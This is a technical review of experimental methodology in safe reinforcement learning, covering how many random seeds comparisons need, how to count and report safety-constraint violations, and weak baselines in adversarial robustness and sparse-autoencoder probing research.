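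The half-width of the confidence interval varied widely between tasks. With ten seeds, it was about 5% of the mean when the ball-shaped robot steered to goals or circled, but about 30% when it pushed a box, when the six-legged robot walked with some feet raised, and when the two-legged robot followed the hazardous path. If these are the usual 95% t intervals, the standard deviation between runs was about 7% of the mean on the tasks with 5% half-widths and 42% on those with 30%. The average half-width with five seeds was 22%, which implies a standard deviation of about 18% of the mean.

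The three-seed intervals were misleadingly narrow on two tasks, box-pushing and arm-reaching. If scores followed a normal distribution, a method's three-seed interval would be narrower than its twenty-seed interval only three or four times in a hundred. More likely, most runs score similarly and a few fail, which fits Tomilin and colleagues' remark that agents on the hardest tasks occasionally learn nothing useful. If a paper used three seeds and none happened to fail, it would report a narrow interval that readers would have no reason to doubt.

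*RLDISCOVER* (2026), which uses a language model to evolve learning algorithms, tested one of its evolved programs on driving a car out of a valley. A run either succeeds, scoring about −130, or fails, scoring exactly −200. The program averaged −178.6 over three seeds and −144.9 over ten, with two failed runs in each case. If the true success rate is 80%, about one in ten three-seed tests will have at least two failures, and about half will have none.

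### Calculating the number of seeds

Let σ be the standard deviation between runs, δ the smallest true difference worth detecting and n the number of seeds per method. The difference between two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). A two-sided test at the 5% level reports a difference when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen in 80% of experiments, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Setting δ equal to 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors and solving for n gives

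n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ² = 15.7 σ²/δ².

If the spread is 20% of the mean, detecting a 20% difference takes about 16 seeds per method, and detecting a 10% difference takes about 63. Halving the difference quadruples the number of seeds required. The table applies the formula to this spread and to the two spreads implied by the CRAX intervals.

| True difference | Spread of 7% | Spread of 20% | Spread of 42% |
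|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 16 | 70 |
| 10% | 8 | 63 | 277 |
| 5% | 31 | 251 | 1,107 |

The smallest entries in the table are too low because the formula treats σ as known. The table still shows that no fixed rule such as "use ten seeds" works for every task, since ten seeds are enough to detect a 10% difference on the steadiest CRAX tasks but far too few to detect a 20% difference on the least steady ones.

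With a spread of 20% and only five seeds, a team has roughly a 35% chance of detecting a true 20% difference, because the observed gap must reach 25% to count as significant. A team that does detect the difference will therefore overstate it, and a later team that tries to reproduce the published gap will probably find a smaller one.

The same arithmetic applies to language model training. *What Broke & Why* measured a spread of five percentage points between runs, so a comparison needs 16 seeds to detect a five-point gain and 44 to detect a three-point gain.

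The formula needs a value for σ, which teams often estimate from a small pilot. Colas and colleagues show that an estimate from five pilot runs can be so low that a team chooses seven seeds when it needs 17. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs, followed by more seeds than the formula gives. For many teams, the pilot would then use more compute than the comparison. If another team has released runs on the same task, they can save compute by taking σ from those.

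Comparing against more baselines also raises the number of seeds needed. A team that tests its method against seven baselines at the 5% level has seven chances of a false alarm. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, the team can divide the level by seven, which raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.69 and the number of seeds from 16 to 25.

### Ranking close rivals

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, asked when a benchmark can reliably rank a whole set of algorithms. They ran each of eight standard algorithms about 334,000 times in each of 14 small environments, such as gridworlds and a cart balancing a pole, which gave them nearly exact averages to treat as the true ones. They then drew from these runs to simulate 1,000 benchmark studies at each of several sizes, from 10 to 1,000 seeds per algorithm in each environment. For each study, they calculated 95% bootstrap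 intervals and checked whether these contained the true averages.

The number of seeds needed for reliable intervals depended on how a study combined the environments into one score. With equal weights, it was more than 100 according to the paper's text but 50 according to a figure caption, which gives 100 only for a scheme that chooses just the environment weights adversarially. Adversarial weights are set by an opponent in a game, so that no algorithm can rank first merely because the weights suit it. When the opponent also chose the algorithm used to scale the scores, both the text and the caption put ten seeds as enough, but only because the intervals were so wide that they separated hardly any algorithms. Jordan and colleagues advise against relying on bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 seeds per pair. Identifying the best algorithm under adversarial weights could take 1,000 seeds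 or more, unless one algorithm is far ahead.

In CRAX, intervals changed little after five seeds. This seems compatible with the result above because Tomilin and colleagues measured how quickly one method's average settles, while Jordan and colleagues measured how many seeds it takes to rank methods that perform similarly. With a spread of 20%, five seeds are enough to estimate one method's average to within about 25%, but separating two methods that differ by 5% takes 251 seeds per method, and a 2% difference takes 1,568. Jordan and colleagues also required all their intervals to be correct at once, which is stricter than checking them one at a time.

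CRAX's ten seeds are enough to show that unconstrained PPO is less safe than PPO-Lagrangian. They are not enough to confirm every win in its summary table, because several wins depended on average costs within half a unit of the limit.

### Pairing and repeated evaluation

Giving both methods the same seeds and comparing them seed by seed can reduce the number of seeds needed. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) explains that this works when a seed that raises one method's score tends to raise the other's. If the correlation between their scores is ρ, pairing multiplies the required number of seeds by 1 − ρ, so a correlation of 0.5 would cut 16 seeds to 8.

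The correlation may be close to zero in practice, because two agents that act differently soon see different data. Reveron-Fonseca trained two kinds of agent on the same 30 seeds, and their success rates had standard deviations of 8.7 and 8.2 points. The paired interval around the difference was about ±4.4 points, and independent seeds would have given about ±4.3, so pairing had almost no effect.

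The same experiment separates random variation in training from random variation in testing. The agents had to find a red ball on a small grid, and Reveron-Fonseca tested each trained agent several times with new random numbers. Detecting a 10-point difference in final success took 11 seeds, and detecting a 5-point difference took 43. Testing each agent three times lowered the number of seeds needed for the 5-point difference only from 43 to 36, because most of the variation came from training.

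The result was different for a yes-or-no verdict on whether a run had "acquired" the task. Repeating the tests changed the verdict for 8 of one agent's 30 runs, and detecting a 10-point difference took 93 seeds. Evaluating each run three times halved that number. In safe RL, the verdict on whether a run met the cost limit is probably just as unreliable for runs near the limit. Reporting the cost itself preserves information that is lost in a yes-or-no verdict.

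Adding seeds also does not make up for having too few test maps. For one of the agents, 64 maps were too few to estimate success on new maps to within five points, no matter how many seeds Reveron-Fonseca could have added.

### Selective use of seeds

These calculations assume that a team chose the number of runs in advance and reports all of them. Henderson and colleagues found that it was not uncommon for papers to report only the best few of several runs. If scores are normally distributed, the best five of ten runs average 0.74 standard deviations above the true mean. If the standard deviation is 20% of the mean, this selection inflates the method's score by about 15%. It also narrows the interval, because the worst runs are left out.

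In one published ranking, an Atari algorithm called CURL appeared to beat an older one, DER, but CURL's evaluation involved taking a maximum over scores. When Agarwal and colleagues evaluated DER the same way, it scored far above CURL's published result.

Stopping when the results look good is harder to spot. Suppose two methods are equally good, and a team tests for a difference after 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 seeds, stopping as soon as p falls below 0.05. Its chance of a false alarm is about 14%, compared with 5% for a single test. The paper might report 15 seeds and so look more careful than most.

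A team can add seeds in stages without this problem if it fixes the rule in advance. With Mathieu and colleagues' method, AdaStop, the team chooses a batch size, a maximum number of runs and an error rate. After each batch, the program compares the observed difference between methods with the differences it gets by shuffling their scores. Its thresholds keep the chance of any false claim, across all batches and pairs of methods, near the chosen error rate. In one demonstration, five runs each were enough to separate SAC from PPO on the half-cheetah, but 30 runs could not separate them on a one-legged hopper. Mathieu and colleagues read the second result as equal performance, but the test could also have missed a small difference. With few runs, AdaStop's guarantee covers claims that two sets of scores differ in some way, but not claims that their averages differ.

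Dropping failed runs hides how often a method fails. Without its two failures, the evolved program in *RLDISCOVER* would have averaged about −131 over eight seeds, and readers would not have learned that it fails one time in five. Patterson and colleagues note that rat researchers commonly exclude animals that perform badly, because they know of genes that cause poor performance on particular tasks. Reinforcement learning researchers have no comparable knowledge to justify excluding runs. A run that crashed because a disk filled up can fairly be repeated with the same seed, but a run that finished and performed badly should be kept in the results.

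Giving the baselines fewer seeds than the new method wastes much of the effort spent on the new method. The shielding paper, for example, gave the baselines three runs in the test most favourable to them. A comparison with ten seeds for the new method and three for a baseline is about as precise as one with 4.6 seeds for each. Splitting the same 13 runs evenly would give each 6.5.

A written plan prevents most of these problems. Before training, Reveron-Fonseca recorded the number of runs and the rule for drawing seeds in a file that the software locked during the runs.

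### Experiments on why a method works

Jordan and colleagues doubt that researchers will ever do enough runs to produce reliable rankings, because environments are becoming slower to run as well as harder. They propose shifting some of the effort to "scientific testing", their term for controlled experiments on how a method works. Researchers would still use benchmarks to check that an idea works outside the controlled setting, but would make weaker claims based on the results.

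One experiment compared two ways of making an agent explore a small four-room maze. One pays a bonus for actions the agent has rarely tried, and the other starts episodes in places it has rarely visited. The experiment measured how close the agent's estimates of future reward came to the best possible values in every position. Over 100 runs, varying the starting place improved the agent's behaviour across more of the maze. Every method still left many positions where the estimates were far from the best values, which a final score would not have shown. In another test, an agent with a large bonus practically ignored the real goals until the bonus wore off, and one with a small bonus tended to settle for the nearer, poorer goal. A benchmark that used only one bonus size would have ranked the method on that choice alone.

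Reveron-Fonseca's study shows that a comparison can rank two agents reliably and still be misinterpreted. An agent with memory beat one without by 25 points, scoring higher on 29 of 30 seeds and tying on the other. Memory let the agent count steps, which was an advantage because episodes ended after 32 steps and rewards shrank with time. When Reveron-Fonseca gave the step number to a memory-free agent of the same size, it came within 3.3 points of the agent with memory. More seeds would have made the 25-point gap more certain, but they would not have shown that knowing the step number, rather than remembering what the agent had seen, could account for most of it.

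Safe RL already has experiments of this kind, such as Stooke and colleagues' test of their added terms across many step sizes for λ.

Scientific testing still requires multiple seeds. Jordan and colleagues used 100 runs in their maze, and they concede that such experiments are not always easier to analyse. If only one run is feasible, they suggest pausing it, changing one component, training briefly, measuring the effect and restoring the original state. This can show how the component affects one agent, but an agent trained with another seed might respond differently.

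An explanation also cannot replace a test of safety. Someone choosing a method for a particular robot needs to know whether it will stay within the cost limit on that robot, which an experiment in a four-room maze cannot show. Testing a method against the limit takes fewer runs than ranking two methods. Because the limit is a fixed number with no noise, the factor of 2 drops out of the formula. Detecting a 20% margin with a 20% spread then takes about 8 seeds, instead of 16 for each of the two methods in a ranking.

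## Counting and reporting safety violations

A team has to reduce thousands of episode costs to a few published numbers, however many seeds it runs. Different summaries of the same episodes can make different methods look safest.

### Three runs with the same total cost

Consider three training runs of 1,000 episodes each, in which every episode lasts the maximum of 1,000 steps. Each unsafe step has a cost of 1, and the cost limit is 25.

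- Run A has a cost of 25 in every episode.
- Run B alternates between episodes that cost 0 and episodes that cost 50.
- Run C has no cost in 975 episodes. In the other 25, the robot spends all 1,000 steps in a hazard.

In the table, Cᵢ is the cost of episode i, N is the number of episodes and d is the limit.

| Measure | Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | Σ Cᵢ | 25,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
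| Mean cost per episode | Σ Cᵢ / N | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Cost rate | Σ Cᵢ / total steps | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Episodes with any cost | Share with Cᵢ > 0 | 100% | 50% | 2.5% |
| Violation rate | Share with Cᵢ > d | 0% | 50% | 2.5% |
| Average excess, as a share of the limit | Σ max(0, Cᵢ − d) / (N × d) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.975 |
| 95th percentile | Lowest cost that 95% of episodes do not exceed | 25 | 50 | 0 |
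| Mean of the worst 10% | Mean of the 100 highest Cᵢ | 25 | 50 | 250 |
| Largest violation | max(0, highest Cᵢ − d) | 0 | 25 | 975 |

The runs tie on total cost, mean cost and cost rate. Run A is the safest and Run C the least safe by average excess, but they swap places when the runs are ranked by the share of episodes with any cost.

The right ranking depends on what the cost represents. If each unsafe step wears down a part by the same amount, the three runs did equal damage. If damage builds up during an episode, as when a motor overheats, run C is by far the worst. Wagner and colleagues consider a third case, in which any unsafe step is a catastrophe, such as hitting a person, and they require the probability of ever entering an unsafe state to be zero. By that standard, run A failed 1,000 times and run C only 25 times, so a measure that ignores costs below the limit would be badly misleading.

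Papers most often report final episodic cost, the mean cost of the finished policy over a set of test episodes. If the episodes above were test episodes, all three policies would meet the limit. Final episodic cost also leaves out everything that happened during training. Wagner and colleagues omit this deliberately because they assume that training takes place in a simulator or another controlled setting where accidents do no harm.

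### How often and by how much

Zhang and colleagues report the violation rate together with the average amount by which a violating episode exceeds the limit. Multiplying the two gives the average excess per episode. For run B this is 0.5 × 25 = 12.5, and for run C it is 0.025 × 975 = 24.4.

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two methods, A-Lag and Safe AD, for agents that adapt from a record of earlier episodes. On a task with a simulated ant, both methods had an average excess of about 2.2 across all episodes, but A-Lag's violations were rarer and larger. A-Lag exceeded its limit in 18% of episodes, by about 12, while Safe AD did so in 36%, by about 6. On the half-cheetah, A-Lag had the lower mean cost but broke its limit more often.

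The average size of a violation is a poor measure by itself, because it can rise when a method improves. Suppose a method has 100 violations of size 5 and ten of size 100, for an average of 13.6. A new version that eliminates all the small violations is safer, but its average rises to 100.

### The case for cost rate

For safety during training, Ray and colleagues recommend the cost rate. They call the choice "nonobvious and potentially controversial" and give several reasons for it. A lower cost rate means fewer unsafe things happened. Unlike total cost, the cost rate can be compared across runs of somewhat different lengths, because it is divided by the number of steps. Multiplying it by the average episode length also gives the average cost per episode, which can be checked against the limit d.

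They also count all cost, not only the cost above the limit, arguing that equal sums of cost usually mean equal amounts of risk. Run A supports counting all of it, because its average excess is zero even though the robot spent 25,000 steps doing something unsafe.

Ray and colleagues admit that cost rate has two weaknesses. A run whose cost swings widely can have the same cost rate as a steady one, as runs A and B do, although the steady one is clearly preferable. A much longer run can also "average away" early harm. If a robot incurs a cost of 20,000 in its first million steps and none afterwards, its cost rate falls from 0.02 after one million steps to 0.002 after ten million, even though the number of accidents hasn't changed. Papers that report cost rate therefore need to report the number of training steps too.

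Cost rate has an advantage over cost per episode when episodes can end early. Suppose the robot in run A fell over after 100 steps in every episode and still incurred a cost of 25 per episode. Its cost per episode would be unchanged, but its cost rate would be 0.25, ten times as high.

### Subtracting the limit before or after averaging

Tomilin and colleagues wanted to know how far each method in CRAX went over the limit during training, so they used a measure called cumulative violation, or CumViol. If Ĉ(t) is the policy's measured cost per episode after t training steps, and training runs from T₀ to T₁, then

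CumViol = 1 / (d(T₁ − T₀)) × ∫ max(Ĉ(t) − d, 0) dt.

A value of 0 means that the measured cost never exceeded the limit. A value of 0.5 means that the excess, averaged over training, was half the limit. Time spent below the limit can't cancel time spent above it, which corrects the main weakness of cost rate.

But Tomilin and colleagues calculate Ĉ(t) from evaluations of the policy, and they evaluate the finished policy by averaging over 128 episodes. If the evaluations during training also average many episodes, episodes below the limit can cancel out violations before the formula subtracts the limit. In Run B, for example, any even number of consecutive episodes has a mean cost of exactly 25, so the excess is zero at every checkpoint and CumViol is 0. Subtracting the limit from each episode's cost before averaging gives 0.5.

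For run C, the answer depends on when the bad episodes happen. Suppose a team averages the costs in ten batches of 100 episodes. If all 25 bad episodes fall in one batch, its mean is 250, its excess is 225, and the average excess over the ten batches is 22.5, or 0.9 of the limit. If the bad episodes are spread evenly, one in every 40, each batch contains two or three. Half the batches then have a mean of 20 and half a mean of 30, so the average excess is only 2.5, or 0.1 of the limit.

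Ray and colleagues argue that a measure of safety during training should cover everything the agent did in training, rather than separate evaluation episodes. The agent explores while it trains, so evaluation episodes with less exploration may miss accidents that exploring caused.

Other papers do the subtraction at different points in the calculation. *CSPO* calls a training epoch unsafe if its average cost exceeds the limit, and reports the share of unsafe epochs after the first 30% of training. Run B would score zero if every epoch had an even number of episodes, and so would Run C if all its bad episodes came in the first 300. Leaving out early training makes sense for studying how steadily a method behaves once it has learned the task, but not for counting the accidents that happened while it was learning.

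*Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) subtracts the cost limit from the average cost of each iteration, adds up the differences, and replaces the total with zero if it is negative. Safe iterations therefore offset unsafe ones. With a limit of 25, a robot that incurred a cost of 50 per episode in the first half of training and nothing in the second half would have a cumulative violation of zero. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) limits the expected cost at each step and adds up only the amounts above the limit, so low cost at one step can't make up for high cost at another. Both papers use the word "violation", but their totals measure different things.

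### Violations during training in CRAX

Even with averaging, CumViol revealed large differences that the final results in CRAX don't show. Tomilin and colleagues calculated it for PPO-Lagrangian, PPOPID, P3O and FOCOPS on the easiest level of each of the eight tasks, with ten seeds.

P3O learned fastest on average but also violated the safety limits most. Tomilin and colleagues report that it had the highest violations on seven of the eight tasks, though two of those are ties at zero on tasks whose limits don't bind. A team might accept more violations for faster learning in a simulator, but with a real robot it would have to pay for any collision damage.

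On the humanoid speed-limit task, all four finished policies met the limit of 25, but P3O exceeded it by an average of more than 25 over the whole of training. Only FOCOPS never exceeded the limit during training, but it barely learned the task, and a humanoid that hardly moves can't break a speed limit. Violations during training are therefore hard to interpret without the reward curve.

Stooke and colleagues designed PPOPID to reduce cumulative violation, and its total was lower than PPO-Lagrangian's on every task where either method violated. The two methods ended training with similar results, so comparing only the finished policies would not have shown PPOPID's main benefit.

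### Unbroken runs of unsafe steps

A robot that clips the edge of a hazard eight times and one that drives through the middle for eight steps have the same cost. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, argue that the second is more dangerous and teaches the agent less about where the hazard's boundary is. Their measure, expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), is based on the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps.

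To calculate it, they:

1. choose a part of training, such as the first third
2. find the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode and divide it by the episode's length
3. take the highest of these values in each rollout, the batch of episodes that the agent collects between updates
4. keep only the highest 10% of the rollout values
5. average the values that remain.

The result lies between 0 and 1. For run C it could be as high as 1, because the robot is unsafe at every step of its bad episodes. In run A, the longest unbroken stretch of unsafe steps could be anywhere from 1 to 25 steps, depending on how the unsafe steps are arranged.

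Eckel and colleagues tested five methods on a simple task in which a moving point has to approach the centre of a forbidden circle without entering the circle. On the hardest level, whether CPO or WCSAC looked safer depended on the measure. Both CPO and WCSAC, a version of SAC that limits the average cost of the worst outcomes, had a cost rate of 0.11. In the last third of training, CPO had the lower EMCC, at 0.20 compared with 0.50 for WCSAC. With episodes of at most 50 steps, those values correspond to unbroken runs of about 10 and 25 steps. But CPO's finished policy had a cost of 8.3, over the limit of 5, while WCSAC's had a cost of 0.01.

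Eckel and colleagues also give an example where short episodes make a method look safe. Early in training on a one-legged hopper, TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower cost per episode than a SAC-based method, partly because its episodes ended sooner. Its EMCC was higher (0.85 compared with 0.76), though the gap is modest for an experiment with three seeds.

EMCC can also make an unsafe policy look safe. Late in training on three of the four circle levels, TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest EMCC because it had learned to drive straight through the forbidden circle by a short route. Its cost stayed at about 9, nearly twice the limit. Eckel and colleagues advise reading EMCC together with the cost curve, which makes this failure easy to spot.

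Comparing EMCC between kinds of algorithm also needs care because the number of episodes per rollout can differ. In these circle experiments, a rollout had ten episodes for CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian but one for the SAC-based methods. The highest of ten values tends to exceed a single value, which puts CPO at a disadvantage. CPO scored lower than WCSAC despite this, which makes the result more convincing. In other comparisons, though, a method could look worse merely because it collects more episodes per update.

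### The worst episodes

Safety engineers often care most about the worst few episodes. A quantile such as the 95th percentile is one way to describe them, but it doesn't measure how costly the episodes beyond it are. Run C's 95th percentile is zero because only 2.5% of its episodes are bad. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) avoids this problem by averaging all the costs in the tail. With 100 test episodes and a 10% tail, CVaR is the mean of the ten highest costs.

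In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) measured it for five standard methods on Safety-Gymnasium. They trained each method three or four times on a task where a simple robot drives to goals among hazards, then tested each finished policy for 100 episodes. The limit was 25. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

| Method | Reward | Mean cost | Mean of the worst 10% | Mean of the other 90% |
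|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 40 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 40 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 43 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 36 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 6 |

CPO is the only method with a mean cost below the limit, but its worst episodes had higher costs than the worst episodes of three methods whose means were more than twice as high. Most of its episodes had almost no cost, and 10% of them accounted for almost three quarters of the total. No method kept its worst 10% of episodes within the limit on this task or on the other two that Tetteh and Fleming tested.

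Stronger constraints on cost did not solve the problem on the same task. Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds, including two that respond directly to the worst episodes, but reward fell to almost nothing while the mean cost of the worst 10% of episodes stayed above about 130. On some running tasks with speed limits, the constraints brought the cost of the worst episodes within the limit and kept the reward. Lowering the limit on mean cost may not reduce the cost of the worst episodes, so teams need to measure that cost separately.

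A policy can also meet a safety limit on average while being unsafe from some starting positions. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) used TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO to train policies to balance a double pendulum, a rod hinged to the end of another rod. The policies mainly pursued the task from some starting positions and mainly avoided safety cost from others. They met the limit on average, but some episodes were about as bad as those of a method that ignores safety.

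The largest violation is the simplest measure, and it can reveal a severe failure that other summaries miss. In a lane-keeping test by Yun and colleagues, a vehicle had to stay within 1.8 metres of the centre line. CPO's worst violation was about 77 metres. But the maximum depends on a single episode and tends to grow with the number of episodes, so it is comparable only between methods tested on the same number.

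### Outlier filters and trimmed averages

Researchers often remove extreme values before plotting data, and a common rule is to drop points more than three standard deviations from the mean. For run C, the standard deviation of episode cost is

√(0.025 × 1,000² − 25²) ≈ 156,

so the filter removes every episode that costs more than 25 + 3 × 156 = 493. That deletes all 25 bad episodes and leaves 975 with no cost at all.

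The filter would still remove the bad episodes if they were less severe. If a fraction p of episodes have the same high cost and the rest have none, each bad episode lies √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations above the mean, whatever its cost. This exceeds 3 whenever p is below 10%, so the filter would remove every failure of a robot that fails in one episode in 20, but none of the failures of a robot that fails in one in five.

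OmniSafe applies a three-standard-deviation filter in a published case study. Its plots show the distribution of rewards and costs over training for several methods, with five seeds each, and the text compares their "Extremes", or largest violations. The plots are weak evidence for that comparison because the filter removes the most extreme costs. The captions disclose the filter but don't give the number of points removed. The filter may have removed only a few harmless points, and real costs are more spread out than run C's, so some large violations would normally remain in the plots. The general finding that PPO-Lagrangian fluctuates more than the other methods may well be right.

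One of OmniSafe's findings also conflicts with CRAX. In the case study, P3O earned slightly less reward than PPO-Lagrangian and stayed within the limit more often, but in CRAX it learned faster on average and had more violations. The tasks, code and length of training all differ, so the filter is one of several possible explanations. Counts of the removed episodes would make the filter easier to rule out.

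Sootla and colleagues deliberately kept outliers in their plots because their goal was a policy that never exceeds the limit, and outliers show whether it ever does.

The interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores, can hide failures in the same way. It suits reward, where the typical run matters most, but it discards the highest costs, which normally include those of failed runs. Suppose seven of eight seeds finish with a cost of 20 and the eighth with 200. The mean is 42.5, over a limit of 25, but the interquartile mean is 20. Someone who trained this method once would have about a one in eight chance of getting an unsafe policy.

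*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the interquartile mean for reward and cost across eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. It also checks each method against the cost limit before comparing rewards, which reduces the risk of missing a method that fails often. A failure in one or two seeds could still go unnoticed in the combined cost.

Yun and colleagues show how much the safety percentage over all episodes can differ from the interquartile mean across seeds. They trained each method with ten seeds to fly a quadrotor below a three-metre ceiling and tested every policy for 1,000 episodes. CPO was safe in 70.0% of all episodes, but the interquartile mean of its ten safety percentages was 83.3%. For SAC with a high fixed penalty, the figures were 99.9% and 100%, and the worst violation hidden by the higher figure was only four millimetres.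 The interquartile mean can also understate safety. In the lane-keeping test, SAC-Lagrangian was safe in 30.0% of all episodes but had an interquartile mean of 16.7%, because a few seeds did much better than the rest. Yun and colleagues report both figures and the worst violation side by side.

### Claims of zero violations

A team that sees no violations in its tests may still have an unsafe policy. If the true chance of a violation is p per episode, the chance of seeing none in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this equal to 0.05, which is approximately

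p = 3/n.

Under the rule of three, a method with no violations in n episodes could still have a violation rate of up to about 3/n, at 95% confidence. That limit is about 2.3% for 128 episodes and 0.3% for 1,000. To support a claim of fewer than one violation in 10,000 episodes, a team needs about 30,000 episodes without any.

These figures apply to one trained policy under the test conditions. They don't cover other seeds, because each seed produces a different policy. To estimate how often other seeds would fail, a team has to treat each seed as one sample. If all five policies from five seeds pass, the share of seeds that would fail could still be as high as 45%, and with ten seeds it could be 26%. Running more test episodes on each policy wouldn't lower either figure. (Both come from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 exactly, because the approximation 3/n is too rough for such small samples.)

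Results can differ widely between seeds. In Yun and colleagues' quadrotor test, the 95% interval around CPO's interquartile mean ran from 33% to 100%. Some of its policies were probably safe in nearly every episode and others in only a few, so a team that trained a single policy could have reported either result.

Sootla and colleagues describe their pendulum policies as safe "with probability 1" after testing five seeds for 100 episodes each. If the 500 episodes are treated as one sample, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 0.6% on the violation rate. They also prove that an ideal version of their method never exceeds the limit if a solution exists. The version they ran replaces an infinite penalty with a finite one, so the proof doesn't fully cover it, and it exceeded the limit in a few episodes of a Safety Gym task.

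A proof that covers the policy in use can support a much stronger claim than testing. Yun and colleagues' method had no violations in 10,000 quadrotor episodes. Their theorem applies to every seed because a safety layer corrects each action, whatever the policy has learned. The guarantee depends on an accurate model of the quadrotor, frequent enough control updates and starting positions from which the backup policy can recover. The tests still help check the code and the approximations.

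### A minimum report

All the measures in this section can be calculated from each episode's cost, length, longest unbroken run of unsafe steps, seed and place in training. Saving these records takes almost no extra computation, and publishing them lets other teams calculate any of these measures that the paper left out. The table lists what a paper should report for every method, including the baselines.

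| What to report | How to calculate it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Final mean cost | Average over test episodes for each seed, with the limit and the number of episodes | Whether the policy meets the usual standard |
| Seeds over the limit | Number of seeds whose final mean cost exceeds the limit, out of all seeds | Failed runs that an average across seeds hides |
| Final violation rate and average excess | Compare each test episode with the limit before averaging | Violations that safe episodes would cancel |
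| Worst episodes | Mean of the worst 10% and the largest single cost | Rare, severe failures |
| Cost rate in training | All training cost divided by all training steps, with the number of steps | How much harm learning caused |
| Average excess in training | Subtract the limit from each training episode's cost, set negative results to zero, then average from the first episode | Swings above the limit that cost rate hides |
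| Longest unsafe run | Longest unbroken run of unsafe steps, with episode length | Long violations and episodes that end early |
| Removed data | Number of runs and episodes removed, their costs and the reason | Failures lost to a filter |
| Upper bound for "zero violations" | 3/n for n test episodes of one policy, with the number of seeds tested | How much risk the tests could have missed |

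## Baselines in robustness, interpretability and language model alignment

Other areas of AI safety have had the same problems with baselines as safe RL. In some of them, researchers later ran the missing baseline, which showed how much of the reported progress remained.

### Early stopping in image classifiers

An image classifier can do well on ordinary photographs and still fail when someone alters the pixels slightly to fool it. The standard defence, adversarial training, trains the classifier on images altered in this way. Researchers judge a defence by its robust error, the share of altered test images that the classifier gets wrong. TRADES, a well-known newer method, had a reported robust error of 43.4% on the CIFAR-10 image collection, which many researchers regarded as a substantial improvement on standard adversarial training.

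*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) found that stopping standard adversarial training early gave the same improvement. People usually train neural networks for as long as they can because more training rarely hurts, but it does hurt in adversarial training. Robust error drops when the size of the training updates is first reduced, then climbs again even though the classifier keeps improving on its training images.

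| Robust error on CIFAR-10 | Standard adversarial training | TRADES, as rerun by Rice and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| At the best point in training | 42.3% | 44.1% |
| At the end of training | 51.4% | 50.6% |

The published TRADES result came from an early point in training. It has an eight-point lead over standard training run to the end, but the lead disappears when both methods stop at their best point. Stopping time is a tunable setting, and the first comparison tuned it only for TRADES. The figures come from slightly different versions of the attack, which changes them by about one percentage point.

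Rice and colleagues chose the stopping point for training using the test images, which could make both methods look better than they are. To check, they trained a smaller network and chose its stopping point using 1,000 separate images. Its robust error was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% when they used the test images, so the choice of images made little difference.

Although several apparent advances did not beat the early-stopped baseline, one newer idea did. Adding extra unlabelled images and stopping early reduced the smaller network's robust error to 40.2%.

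According to *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), early stopping had become the default, but it matters less when the training set includes 20 million computer-generated images. Without those images, the best classifier appeared around the 86th of 400 passes through the data, and with them it appeared at the end. A baseline tuned without the generated images would therefore have needed retuning once they were added.

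### Sparse autoencoders and simple probes

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network is doing from its internal activity. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites this activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope each feature corresponds to something a person can name, such as "mentions of living rooms". Nobody has a list of a language model's true concepts to check the features against, so the best available test is whether SAEs help with a practical task.

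One such job is probing, which means training a small classifier on a model's internal activity to detect a property of the text. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 probing tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or ungrammatical sentences. Their baselines were five ordinary classifiers trained directly on the model's activity, with ten settings each. The SAE probes were trained on 16 or 128 selected features.

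The team tested whether adding SAE probes to the five baseline methods would improve performance. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data, which avoids the common mistake of trying many SAEs and reporting the best test score. They picked SAE probes for 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding them slightly lowered average test performance. SAE probes also didn't help on average when the team reduced the training data, made one class rare or corrupted some of the labels.

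An earlier study by researchers at Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that its baseline was too weak. The SAE probes in that study used every word of the prompt, and the baseline combined information across words in a way that works poorly for raw activity. The table shows how often SAE probes won in Kantamneni and colleagues' own tests.

| SAE probe | Baseline | SAE win rate |
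|---|---|---|
| Reads the last token | Reads the last token | 2.2% |
| Reads the whole prompt | Reads the last token | 19.6% |
| Best of both kinds | Best of both kinds, with a learned way of weighting the tokens | 8.7% |

(A token is a word or part of a word.) More than half of the apparent success in the second row disappeared once the baseline could use the whole prompt too. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes a pattern in which the team was "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs" until it found a strong baseline.

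The comparison was slightly uneven because the baselines included five kinds of classifier, while the SAE probes used only one. The team accepts that more work on SAE probes might improve them. SAEs had one clear success, on a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, where a single SAE feature did much better than the baseline on the sentences whose original labels were wrong.

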